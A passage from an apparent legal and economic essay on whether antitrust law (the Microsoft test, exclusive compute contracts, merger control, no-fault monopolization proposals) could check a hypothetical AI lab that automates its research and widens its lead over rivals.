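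This is good evidence for Goldstein and Salib, especially because METR thinks Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. Even a few months at double speed should have opened a clear gap if nobody else had sped up. OpenAI and Google have probably accelerated too, or learned from what Anthropic did. But Google designs its own chips and has a very profitable search business, so its recovery is weak evidence that a smaller company could do the same.

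Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better test of the claim that followers make the leader's abilities cheap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each major open-weight release lagged behind the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. The best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

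Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in its earlier estimate. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the gap in cybersecurity is six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on questions like those in a public test, sometimes without meaning to.

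The measured gap between the leading model and its rivals depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved most of its index to private or held-out questions in October, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. One of the widest gaps was on a set of 70 scientific research tasks that agents carry out on a computer. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of them and Kimi K3.1 Pro 34%, while the best model available for download at the time completed 13%. This gap matters more for Lab A than the overall score does, because a follower needs models that can do research before it can automate its own.

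The trend is also disputed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would close the present gap of about 4.4 months in a little under a year. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and its projection is hard to reconcile with the results on private tests.

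All these figures depend on what labs choose to release or show to testers. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company finishes a model in January, uses it for research and starts selling it in July, a follower that matches it in September looks two months behind but is actually eight.

Customers also do not switch as soon as a rival catches up. By the count Barnett cites, ChatGPT still had 75% of the American chatbot market in December 2025, and Google's Gemini had almost 6%. A company can therefore keep market power for a while after losing its technical lead.

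### When the leader improves faster

Goldstein and Salib do not analyse automated research, and their argument depends on followers improving at about the same rate as the leader. If both move at the same speed, a follower six months behind stays six months behind, and each of the leader's advances becomes cheap half a year later. If the leader moves faster, the delay can keep growing.

A lab could fall behind even if its training costs halve every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib expect. Costs fall for everyone when researchers publish their methods or take them to new employers. Suppose instead that Lab A's agents find ways to halve its costs every four months and it keeps them secret, while Lab B's costs still halve every eight. After two years, Lab A can train a given model for 1/64 of the original cost and Lab B for 1/8, so Lab B has to spend eight times as much as Lab A on the same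 model.

Their argument would largely hold if followers automated their research too. Suppose any lab's pace doubles once its models reach a certain level, and Lab B reaches that level three months after Lab A. In those three months, Lab A makes as much progress as it would have made in six months at the old pace. After that, both labs move at the new pace, so Lab B still reaches every level three months after Lab A. On any particular task, Lab A can charge a monopoly price for only three months.

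But the gap between the two labs' models has doubled, from three months of progress at the old pace to six. If research keeps accelerating, a three-month delay will mean an ever larger gap in ability. Customers who can wait will still get a cheap substitute soon, but those racing their own competitors, such as drug companies hoping to patent a molecule first, may have to pay whatever Lab A charges.

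Lab B might also keep up by learning from Lab A. It could hire Lab A's researchers, and Goldstein and Salib mention reports that Meta offered packages of $100 million to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic. It could also train its own model on the answers of Lab A's model, which is called distillation. This can be much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently, but Lab B can't do it with models that Lab A keeps for internal use, because it can't query them.

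Such leaks could stop the gap between labs from growing indefinitely. Suppose Lab A works at twice the old pace and Lab B at the old pace, but Lab B also picks up a tenth of the gap each month through hiring and copying. If the gap starts at three months of old-pace progress, it reaches about eight months after a year, compared with 15 without the leaks. It never passes ten months, because at that point Lab B picks up a month of progress every month, which cancels out Lab A's extra speed. In general, the gap settles at (*a* − *b*)/*s*, where *a* and *b* are the labs' own speeds and *s* is the share of the gap that Lab B picks up each month.

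Lab A covers ten months of old-pace progress in five months. If it released its models promptly, Lab B would therefore appear five months behind by release date, close to the gap for open-weight models today. So a steady lag is weak evidence that the leader is not moving faster. The calculation also shows when catching up would fail. If Lab A's speed rises to three times the old pace, the limit on its lead doubles to 20 months, and if its speed keeps rising there is no limit. Better secrecy that halved the share leaking out would also double the limit.

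The gap could widen further because a lab that falls behind loses customers and then has less to spend on the computing power its experiments need. Investors may cover the shortfall if they expect the lab to recover, as they did for OpenAI and Anthropic when Google looked far ahead.

Aghion and Howitt's argument also depends on outsiders being able to invent. In the two economists' 1992 model, the next invention comes from an outsider, because the current leader gains less from replacing its own product. Outsiders can do this because they have access to the same kind of researchers as the leader. Automated research could end that equal access, since the best researchers might be models that only the leader can use. If Lab A's rivals then gave up, fewer companies would be making the large, uncertain bets that Goldstein and Salib want to protect.

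## The view that existing law can reach the contracts and acquisitions around the lead

Lab A is simpler than any real lab. A company that automates its research still needs chips, data centres, staff, customers and money, and it gets nearly all of them through contracts and investments that competition law already covers. On this view, authorities can deal with much of a real lab's lead without having to condemn its research.

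Computing power is the clearest example. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes a supply chain in which only one company could make the machines that print the most advanced chips, only one could manufacture Nvidia's best AI chip, and three cloud companies held 65% of their market in 2023. He fears that these companies will use their positions to take over AI, so that the winners are those with the best access to chips rather than the best models. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi want authorities to act early. Many competition officials admitted to them that their agencies had missed how a few companies came to dominate digital markets, and they think it "far easier to keep markets contestable than to try to restore contestability".

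### The *Microsoft* test

The standard American test for exclusionary conduct comes from *U.S. v. Microsoft Corp* (2001), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The case concerned Microsoft's efforts to protect Windows, which had about 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers. Netscape's Navigator browser and Java, a programming technology made by Sun, threatened that position. If developers wrote their programs for either one, the programs would run on any operating system, and customers would have less reason to buy Windows.

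A plaintiff first has to show that the monopolist's conduct harms competition, not just one competitor. If the monopolist then makes a convincing case that the conduct lowers costs or improves the product, the plaintiff has to show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Evidence of what managers intended matters only if it helps the court work out the conduct's likely effects.

Under this test, the court allowed Microsoft to give its browser away, and even to pay people to use it, because an attractive price is a normal way to compete. It also allowed a version of Java that ran faster on Windows but was incompatible with Sun's. But it condemned Microsoft's exclusive contracts with 14 of the 15 largest internet access providers in North America, which did not make any product better or cheaper. Netscape could still post disks to customers or offer downloads, but the contracts had closed one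 of the two most efficient ways to reach them. The court also condemned Microsoft for pressing Intel to stop helping Sun with Java. A lab that pressed a chip maker to abandon a rival would be in much the same position.

Microsoft argued that nobody had proved Navigator or Java would have become a serious alternative to Windows, but the D.C. Circuit did not require such proof. It asked whether Navigator and Java were plausible threats at the time, and whether shutting out young rivals of this kind was reasonably capable of helping a monopolist keep its power. Nobody can reconstruct how a product would have developed if the monopolist had behaved lawfully, so the court made the monopolist bear that uncertainty.

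This rule would help a plaintiff against Lab A because a judge would not have to decide whether followers will catch up with a lab that automates its research, which economists cannot predict with confidence. It would be enough that Lab B, or a developer of open-weight models, was a plausible threat when Lab A shut it out. But the plaintiff would still have to prove monopoly power and an exclusionary act, and the court wanted clearer evidence that the conduct had preserved the monopoly before it would break up Microsoft.

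### Contracts for computing power

A lab that rents chips for five years takes them off the market, as any large customer does. The legal risk begins when the supplier also promises not to serve a rival. Courts then ask how much of the market the promise closes to rivals. The D.C. Circuit noted that plaintiffs suing under Section 1 usually have to show that 40% or 50% is closed, but held that a smaller share may be enough against a monopolist under Section 2.

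Whether competition law reaches an exclusive supply deal can depend on which chips the court counts. Suppose cloud companies have six million advanced chips to rent, and other companies keep four million for their own models. Lab A rents one million, and suppliers that own three million of the rental chips agree not to serve Lab B. The agreement covers 50% of the chips for rent but only 30% of all the chips. The 50% figure seems the better guide, since Lab B cannot rent chips that a competitor is using. Lab A would reply that a high enough price might persuade the competitor to rent some out.

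Lab A would also need a justification. A court would probably accept that a cloud company might refuse to build a huge data centre for one tenant unless the tenant commits to paying for it for years. But that does not explain why the company should turn Lab B away from its other data centres.

Slawson doubts that AI labs can impose such terms, because a supplier will refuse to give up its other customers unless the lab accounts for much of the supplier's sales. He also points out that large technology companies have their own computing power, so a rival's deals could not deprive them of it. This was a fair description of the market in 2023, but it would be less convincing if Lab A had become the largest customer of several cloud companies. A small Lab B would also be more exposed than Google.

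Courts also consider how long the contracts last. In *Omega Environmental v. Gilbarco* (1997), a federal appeals court accepted exclusive contracts that covered 38% of a market for petrol pumps, partly because distributors could leave at short notice and all of them would be free within a year. A lead in AI can last less than a year, so even contracts that short could remain in force for the whole lead.

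The other practice that could turn a chip shortage into market power is tying, or selling one product only to customers who also take another. 鲍 writes in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, which relays a Reuters report, that American officials are asking whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of its AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up. A lab that is short of chips can hardly refuse such an offer, even if it prefers another company's equipment.

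Lab A could do something similar with its best model by selling it only to customers who also took its coding tool. In *Microsoft*, the court found no good reason for Microsoft to mix browser and Windows code in the same files, which made the browser impossible to remove safely. But it accepted that Windows could sometimes override the user's choice of browser, because Microsoft gave technical reasons that the plaintiffs did not rebut. This suggests that Lab A could design its tool and model to work well together, but would take a legal risk if it made the model work badly in other companies' tools for no technical reason. Tying of this kind would spread Lab A's lead to other products, but it would do little to speed up the research, except by bringing in money.

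### Terms that bar competing models

The leading labs restrict what customers may build with their models. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, customers may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with certain exceptions. Customers own the output, but OpenAI may suspend those who break this rule. OpenAI's *Education terms* contain a similar ban on using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms are broader, forbidding customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", which could cover ordinary software as well as models.

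These clauses could greatly slow followers' efforts to catch up. If hiring and copying limit Lab A's lead to 10 months, and half of what Lab B learns this way comes from training on Lab A's answers, a ban that stopped such training would raise the limit to 20 months.

Lab A would have a good justification for banning training on its models' answers. A lab that could not prevent this cheap copying might invest less or sell fewer of its models. Lab A could also argue that it should be free to set conditions on sales to Lab B, since it generally has no duty to sell to Lab B.

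That last argument is weaker when the clause binds customers who are not yet rivals. Suppose a drug company uses Lab A's model to write ordinary code for a chemistry model that it hopes to sell one day. The company is not copying Lab A's answers, and the D.C. Circuit's rule on young rivals could apply to it. If other labs sell models that are nearly as good, and their terms allow this use, the company can switch to one of those. But if Lab A's model is the only one that can do the work, the clause may keep the company out of the market altogether.

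Lab A also could not rely on owning the model. When Microsoft argued that its copyright entitled it to license Windows on whatever terms it liked, the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument, saying that owning a baseball bat does not excuse every use of it. In a recent European precedent on restrictive licences, Google had required phone makers that wanted its app store to install its search app and browser, and not to sell phones with unapproved versions of Android. Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reported in July 2026 that Google had lost its final appeal. A claim against the ordinary ban on copying would still probably fail, but a broad clause that Lab A enforced only against promising newcomers would be much harder to defend.

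### Which deals the authorities can review

Merger control does not require the buyer to have monopoly power or to have done anything wrong, so it could apply while Lab A's lead was still three months. Whether an authority hears of a deal depends first on filing thresholds, which in the United States are based mainly on the size of the deal. The basic US threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million. US agencies can also challenge smaller deals, including completed ones.

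The EU's main test requires the companies to have combined worldwide revenue of more than €5 billion, and at least two of them to each have more than €250 million of revenue in the EU. This suits AI badly because a start-up can have valuable researchers or technology long before it has many customers. A UK rule fits Lab A better. Since January 2025, the UK authority has been able to investigate if one company has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million of UK revenue, and the other has some connection with the country, even if it has no revenue.

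The EU has tried to fill its gap by relying on national authorities. In 2024 Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers get more work from their AI chips. Verdict put the price at $700 million. Weil's *Catch me if you can* explains that the deal was too small for both the European and the Italian thresholds, but that Italian law lets the national competition authority call in some smaller deals. The Italian authority called in this one and referred it to the European Commission, which approved it without conditions in December 2024.

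Nvidia sued anyway in January 2025. It relies on *Illumina/Grail*, a September 2024 judgment in which the EU's top court stopped the Commission from taking cases from national authorities that had no power to review them. Italy's authority had that power, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral* questions whether this gives companies enough certainty, because they cannot tell quickly whether an authority will call in their deal. If countries adopt different powers, companies may also start notifying several authorities to be safe, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Refers to the Commission the Nvidia/Run:ai Acquisition*.

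The EU court's ruling is due in December 2026. It will not undo the Run:ai purchase, but if Nvidia wins, the Commission may lose its main way of reviewing a large lab's purchase of a small start-up. Countries with their own powers could still review such purchases, depending on the court's reasons.

Once an authority has a case, it must show that the deal would harm competition. This is fairly easy if one of only four leading labs buys another. American courts presume that a merger is unlawful if it gives one company an undue share of a concentrated market, and in *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) the Supreme Court thought 30% was clearly enough.

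An acquisition is harder to block if the target does not yet compete with the buyer. When the FTC tried to stop Meta from buying Within, a maker of virtual-reality fitness software, it argued that Meta would otherwise have entered that market itself. In 2023 the judge required a probability of entry noticeably greater than 50%, and the FTC lost. The standard in *Microsoft* is easier for plaintiffs to meet, so an authority might do better to challenge a monopolist's purchase of a young rival under Section 2, though it would then have to prove that the buyer has a monopoly.

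European law has moved the other way. Booking has 60% to 70% of the European market for online hotel agencies, and the Commission blocked its purchase of eTraveli, a flight agency, in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2026. Schrepel (2026) reports in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* that the court accepted that an increase in market share "limited to a few tenths of a per cent" can be enough to block a deal if it helps a dominant company keep its position. A dominant Lab A could therefore have trouble buying even a small company that brought it a steady flow of customers. Schrepel considers the ruling narrow, and Booking can still appeal.

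### Stakes, partnerships and hired teams

Large technology companies have mostly bought stakes in AI labs and signed cloud contracts with them, rather than buying the labs outright. American law can reach a stake that gives no control. Du Pont bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and the government sued 30 years later. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the stake was unlawful because it had helped du Pont win General Motors' orders for paint and fabrics. The EU's merger rules apply only if the buyer gains control, meaning decisive influence over the company. The UK's authority can act at a lower threshold, when an investor gains "material influence" over a company's policy.

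FTC staff reported in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors had gained rights to a share of revenue or profits, along with some consultation and exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff thought the partnerships could make it harder for the labs to change cloud companies, reduce other developers' access to computing power and talent, and give investors sensitive information about the labs. But they did not conclude that the partnerships broke the law.

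The UK competition authority looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for more than a year before deciding in March 2025 that it could not review the partnership as a merger. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved to actual control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. The authority added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

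A company can also hire a start-up's staff and license its technology without buying any shares. Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi. The UK authority treated the team and its know-how as a business, so it could review the deal as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission agreed that the deal was a merger but had no power to review it, because the countries that had referred the case withdrew their requests after *Illumina/Grail*.

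In a $20 billion deal, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives, but did not buy the company. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid a merger review, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). American courts have not settled how merger law applies to such deals.

Hiring a whole team matters particularly in automated research. At Anthropic, people still supplied the ideas while AI agents did much of the rest, so a small group that knows how to organise this work could be worth more than a start-up's products. If Lab A hired Lab B's whole research team and licensed its models, it would gain most of the benefit of buying the company. Ordinary recruitment is lawful, but an agreement between the labs not to recruit from each other would be unlawful even if neither had market power.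 In 2010, Apple, Google and four other companies settled a Justice Department case over agreements not to approach one another's staff.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

The largest current test of merger control in AI involves a chip company rather than a lab. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that up to $1 billion of this will go towards keeping Hugging Face's staff. The site holds more than three million models, and 18 million developers use it.

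The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. An older investigation of Nvidia's sales practices and investments is also under way. In July, France's competition authority described its own Nvidia case as almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). By late October the Justice Department had not publicly announced a challenge or a second request, the demand for documents that opens an in-depth review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

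European authorities are in a weaker position because Hugging Face earns only about $150 million a year (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*), which puts the purchase well below the Commission's usual threshold. The Run:ai ruling is therefore important for this purchase, which is about 18 times as large as the Run:ai deal. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate, fearing that Europe would exchange its dependence on a few companies' models for dependence on Nvidia's chips.

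Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other companies' chips, cloud services and models. Jensen Huang, who had championed open models, has since left Nvidia's leadership. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported in November that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had reaffirmed his commitment to open-source AI but Nvidia's strategy had become uncertain. New management can drop such a promise unless an authority has made it an enforceable condition of approval.

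The purchase might help followers catch up with a closed leader. Nvidia sells more chips when many companies run their own models, so it has a reason to support open-weight developers against labs such as OpenAI. But it also has a reason to favour models that run best on its own chips. Lab A would have different interests if it bought the site, because open-weight models might be its strongest remaining competition. It could gradually make them harder to find. An authority would have a stronger case against that purchase, although blocking it would not change Lab A's lead in research.

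### Buying a rival that is failing

Lab A might also be able to buy its rivals cheaply. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that an AI bust like the American railroad collapse could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The Northern Pacific railroad failed in 1893. In 1901 its owners and those of the competing Great Northern put both lines under one holding company, which the Supreme Court ordered broken up in 1904.

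A long lead could produce the same result without a general collapse. Suppose Lab B loses customers and its investors stop funding research. An outside buyer would pay $20 billion to keep it running as a competitor. Lab B's staff and computing contracts are worth as much to Lab A, which would also earn an extra $5 billion a year for four years if Lab B disappeared. Ignoring interest, Lab A can therefore bid up to $40 billion, half of it for the loss of competition, and Lab B's creditors will want to accept.

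In the United States, a company can defend such a purchase by showing that the target is failing. The Supreme Court's strict test in *Citizen Publishing* (1969) requires that the target face a grave probability of failure, have little prospect of recovering through bankruptcy, and have no other available purchaser. The American agencies look for a reasonable offer from a buyer who would harm competition less, and an offer can be reasonable even if it is lower than the leader's. The $20 billion bid would therefore defeat Lab A's defence. EU and UK law have similar rules.

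Finding another buyer takes time. A lab that spends $1 billion a month and has $6 billion left cannot wait for a long review, and its researchers may leave before the review ends. An authority can improve the chances of an independent sale by making clear early that it will oppose a sale to the leader. But if no other buyer appears and Lab B closes, merger control can do little to stop Lab A from hiring the staff one by one, renting the chips and taking the customers.

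### Changing one fact about Lab A

Each case in the table is the original Lab A with one feature of its business changed. The law is American except where the table mentions the UK.

| Feature | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful or open to review |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Lab A rents chips for five years and uses them | It pays suppliers with most of the chips for rent to turn Lab B away |
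| Other products | It sells a coding tool that works well with its model | Once it has monopoly power, it refuses to sell the model without the tool |
| Customers | It lowers its prices for everyone | Once it has monopoly power, it makes most large customers promise not to buy from Lab B |
| Staff | It recruits Lab B's researchers one at a time | It hires the whole team and licenses the models, which the UK could review as a merger |
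| Investment | It buys 2% of Lab B with no say in how Lab B is run | It buys 25% and can influence Lab B's research plans |
| Acquisition | It buys a small supplier that has many competitors | It buys Lab B |

Lab A's changes affecting other products and customers create legal risk only when it has monopoly power or is dangerously close to it. Its acquisitions and agreements can create legal risk from the start, because merger control and the rules on agreements do not require monopoly power. So existing law is better at stopping a modest leader from buying or contracting its way to dominance than at dealing with a leader that is already dominant.

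### What the law would leave in place

The main objection is that these remedies apply to contracts and acquisitions but don't change the research itself. A court can end an unlawful contract and an authority can block a purchase, but neither makes Lab B's researchers faster, so Lab A could obey every order and still extend its lead.

How serious this is depends on how much of the lead came from the unlawful conduct. In the original example, Lab A leads by 27 months after two years. If exclusive computing contracts also slow Lab B by a fifth, the lead is just under 32 months. If a court then ends the contracts, the lead keeps growing, but by one month each month instead of 1.2. On these figures the objection is right, since the contracts account for less than five months of the lead.

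The contracts would matter much more if they delayed Lab B's own automation. Suppose again that a lab's pace doubles when its models reach a certain level, and that Lab B is three months away from the level Lab A has just reached. Without exclusive contracts, the gap settles at six months of progress, measured at the old pace. If a six-month exclusive contract deprives Lab B of chips and halves its pace, Lab B takes six months to reach that level, and the gap settles at 12 months, half of it due to the contract.

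If a court ended that contract after three months, the gap would settle at nine months instead of 12. A ruling after six months would not reduce the gap, because the contract would already have expired and Lab B would be moving as fast as Lab A. Under the reasoning in *Omega*, a judge might well think a six-month contract too short to do harm.

Blocking a purchase can be worthwhile even if the lead keeps growing. An independent Lab B gives customers an alternative for work that does not need the best model, and its researchers may find an approach that Lab A's agents have missed. These benefits shrink as Lab B falls further behind, and they disappear if it runs out of money.

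## The view that lasting dominance should be enough

Lab A could obey every order that existing law allows and still dominate its market for years. Supporters of no-fault liability would let the government act because the dominance has lasted, without proving that the company did anything wrong. American lawyers and economists developed this idea mainly between 1968 and 1980. Congress never enacted it, but Britain, Germany and the EU have since passed laws that adopt parts of it.

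### The American proposals

In late 1967 President Lyndon Johnson asked a group of lawyers and economists, led by Phil Neal of the University of Chicago, to review the antitrust laws. The Neal Report, finished in July 1968, found that merger law could stop companies from buying their way to a concentrated market, but that nothing dealt with markets that were already concentrated and stayed that way. Neal's group also thought that a few large firms could keep prices high without any agreement, because each would consider how the others were likely to react. A court can't order companies to ignore one another, so the group wanted to increase the number of companies.

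Its proposed Concentrated Industries Act would have broken up leading firms until none had more than 12% of its market, leaving at least nine firms in each market. A company could have objected that a break-up would lose substantial economies of scale. The Act would not have imposed criminal penalties or triple damages.

The proposal relied on a theory that the structure of a market largely determines how firms behave and how well customers do. Hovenkamp (2009), in *Introduction to The Neal Report and the Crisis in Antitrust*, explains that this theory was orthodox economics in 1968 but was about to collapse. Economists were already disputing that high profits proved market power, and Robert Bork, a member of Neal's group, dissented. Richard Nixon's election ended any political interest in the plan. Neal's group also saw no evidence that large firms or concentrated industries did more research.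 The assumption that size doesn't increase research would be weak in AI if more computing power lets a lab's agents run more experiments.

Williamson (1972), in *Antitrust Enforcement and the Modern Corporation*, gave a different reason for acting, which suits Lab A better. Rivals normally wear down a dominant firm's position. If they fail for years, and economies of scale, patents and illegal conduct don't explain it, then competition has failed. The two possible causes are luck and incompetent rivals. Williamson thought General Motors came to dominate diesel locomotives because the makers of steam locomotives responded so badly.

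Luck can have lasting effects even after it runs out. Suppose two firms each sell 100 units a year. By luck, one grows by 50% a year for three years while the other grows by 10%, so they end up selling about 338 and 133 units a year. The lucky firm now has 72% of the market. If both then grow by 10% a year, it keeps that share indefinitely, although it no longer grows faster than its rival.

In automated research, early luck could matter more, because a better model also speeds up the lab's later research. Lab A might owe its original three-month lead to one experiment that happened to work. But Williamson made an exception for superior management, and he admitted that claims of superior management are hard to evaluate. Lab A would say that its researchers chose the experiment well, and a judge would have little basis for deciding how much of the result was due to skill.

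Donald Turner, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, was stricter. He proposed a time limit on monopoly power that rests partly on early success, however the company achieved it, with exceptions for economies of scale and unexpired patents. The patent exception would not help Lab A if it relied on secrecy. Patents expire and require inventors to publish their methods, while Lab A could keep its training methods secret for as long as its staff didn't reveal them. To qualify for the other exception, it would have to argue that its research only works on a large scale.

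Richard Posner, later a prominent judge, objected that markets usually remove such monopolies about as quickly as the courts could. Williamson replied that this was true on average but perhaps not in the most concentrated markets.

Senator Philip Hart's 1973 bill, the Industrial Reorganization Act, went further than either Williamson or Turner. Courts would have presumed monopoly power if four or fewer companies had half of a market's sales, if companies had not seriously competed on price for three years, or if a company had earned more than 15% a year after tax on its net worth for five years. A company could have answered that its power came solely from valid patents or that breaking it up would lose substantial economies. An introduction to Manne's *Testimony on the Proposed Industrial Reorganization Act of 1973* describes the theory behind the bill as largely discredited.

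Hart's tests would fit AI poorly. Four labs probably already have more than half the sales of leading models, so the presumption would apply while they were still overtaking one another every few weeks. The profit test could miss a lab that is moving further ahead, because a lab that spends everything it earns on research may report no profit.

By the late 1970s supporters were asking for less. Turner and Philip Areeda, who wrote the leading antitrust treatise, would have let only the government sue over substantial and persistent monopoly power, and only for a forward-looking order. In 1979 a national commission on antitrust recommended that Congress study a similar rule. Handler and Steuer (1980) complained in *Attempts to Monopolize and No-Fault Monopolization* that the commission had never defined "persistent" and could not say whether the rule would affect five companies or a thousand.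 One commission member did report an example that had circulated informally, a 65% share held for five years.

The commission's main reason for the rule was that monopoly power rarely lasts without some wrongdoing, so making the government prove the wrongdoing wastes time. Handler and Steuer answered that patents, trade secrets and natural monopolies can all last without wrongdoing. Lab A is an example, since its research is lawful by assumption. The commission's argument may justify investigating a real lab whose contracts nobody has seen, but a case against Lab A needs Williamson's argument that dominance can be a problem even if everyone behaved well.

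Lande and Zerbe's reading of Section 2 would make a new statute unnecessary. They think that to "monopolize" simply meant to acquire a monopoly, and they rely on dictionaries, legal treatises and court cases from around 1890. Section 2 contains no exception for a company that won its monopoly fairly, and they argue that judges who follow the text should not add one. They would apply the same reading to attempts to monopolize, so the government might be able to sue Lab A before it dominated the market.

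One difficulty is that Section 2 is also a criminal law. If courts read it as requiring no fault, Lab A could face prosecution, and owe its rivals triple damages, for making a better model. Lande and Zerbe consider whether courts could avoid the criminal penalties by refusing to read the statute in a way that gives absurd results. The Supreme Court would still have to abandon *Trinko*. But *High Tech Monopolies*, a response to two articles about digital platforms and young rivals, argues that existing precedents would defeat milder reforms too.

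In *Competition in the Digital Marketplace*, a letter to a congressional subcommittee, Lande (2020) also suggested a compromise in which Congress would create a presumption against any company with more than 67% of a market. The company could rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that it lacked monopoly power, so having the best product would be no defence.

The table assumes that four labs together have more than 70% of sales from the start, and that Lab A alone passes 70% at the end of its second year and stays above that level.

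| Rule | Trigger | Duration | When it would apply to Lab A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neal Report (1968) | Four firms with 70% of sales; orders against those with 15% | High and stable for a considerable period | After some years, and to Lab B too if it has 15% |
| Williamson (1972) | One firm with more than 60% | Persistent, with no fixed period | After some years, unless Lab A proves superior management or economies of scale |
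| Hart's bill (1973) | Four firms with 50%, or either of the other two signs | Any one of the last three years for the sales test | From the start, unless a break-up would lose substantial economies |
| The commission's informal example (1979) | One firm with 65%, and annual sales above $500 million | Five years | End of the seventh year |
| Lande (2020) | One firm with more than 67% | None | End of the second year |

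When Lab A passes 70%, its lead is 27 months of work at the old pace. By the end of the seventh year, the lead has grown to 87 months. A five-year rule gives rivals plenty of time to catch up, but if they can't, the government starts its case only after the lead has more than tripled.

### Objections and replies

Lao (2020), in *No-Fault Digital Platform Monopolization*, a paper about Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook, wants stronger enforcement of Section 2 but opposes dropping the requirement of bad conduct. She argues that the economic theory behind the older proposals has eroded, and that the government should have reliable evidence that the benefits outweigh the losses before it restructures some of the country's most creative companies. She would address harms such as fake news or inequality through privacy, tax and labour law.

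She also doubts that a no-fault rule would be as simple as it looks. Someone would have to choose what triggers it, whether to measure power by market share or by size, and how much discretion to give enforcers. Lao would instead have the agencies bring bolder cases, take a broader view of what counts as exclusionary, and rely more on evidence of intent. These changes would help against a lab that used questionable contracts, but not against Lab A.

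The choice of measure is particularly awkward in AI because a lab's rank in sales can differ greatly from its rank in research. ChatGPT had 75% of the American chatbot market by the count Barnett cites. That share is enough for Lande's presumption if chatbots are a separate market, yet OpenAI has repeatedly lost first place on tests of model ability. A lab could also have the best model but few customers because it had kept the model for its own researchers.

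A trigger based on sales might even encourage this. Suppose a rule applies at 65% and Lab A has 64%. To stay below the threshold, Lab A can raise its prices, turn away new customers and move the spare chips to research. Customers then pay more and Lab A's lead grows faster. Neal's group considered that companies might restrict output to stay below a threshold, and hoped they would have less reason to if the law contained no penalties. But Lab A would be trying to avoid a break-up, which could cost it far more than a fine.

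Critics worry most that a no-fault rule would weaken the incentive to invest. Handler and Steuer thought the commission had not properly considered this, and Lande and Zerbe concede that such a rule could send a confusing signal to firms that are competing hard but fairly. Supporters usually reply that the several years of monopoly profit a company can keep before the rule applies should be reward enough.

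The strength of this reply depends on when the profits arrive. Suppose investors discount future profits by 15% a year, and the government ends the monopoly after five years. If Lab A's profit would have stayed the same each year, the first five years account for about half of the monopoly's total value. If the profit would have grown by 10% a year, they account for only a fifth. With a first-year profit of $10 billion, the growing monopoly is worth $200 billion if it is never ended and about $40 billion if it is ended after five years.

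Under the rule, a lab that was certain to succeed would still spend $30 billion on the research, but not $50 billion. A lab with a one-in-four chance would spend at most $10 billion under the rule and $50 billion without it. So a time limit could deter some expensive and risky research, especially where investors expected the lead to keep growing. But Lab B's investors have more reason to keep funding research if they know Lab A will have to share or sell something after five years. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger in AI.

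A good remedy would also be hard to find. In *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly*, Hovenkamp warns that breaking up firms with large economies of scale has in the past led to higher prices, lower output or business failure. He suggests that it is sometimes better to divide a platform's ownership and management but keep its assets together. Williamson had already pointed out that any company created by a breakup would need enough skilled people, as well as physical assets, to survive. This would be a serious problem in breaking up a lab whose methods only a few hundred researchers understand.

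Supporters can reply that the government need not break up every company that meets the trigger. It could start with a milder remedy, such as making it easier for customers to leave. The European laws work roughly this way, though they still allow a break-up in some form.

### British market investigations

The oldest of these powers is the British market investigation, now in the Enterprise Act 2002. The Competition and Markets Authority can open one if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. The feature can be the structure of the market, such as one company's large share, and the Act sets no minimum share or revenue. If the investigation confirms the problem, the authority can cap prices, require a company to supply others or make it sell part of its business.

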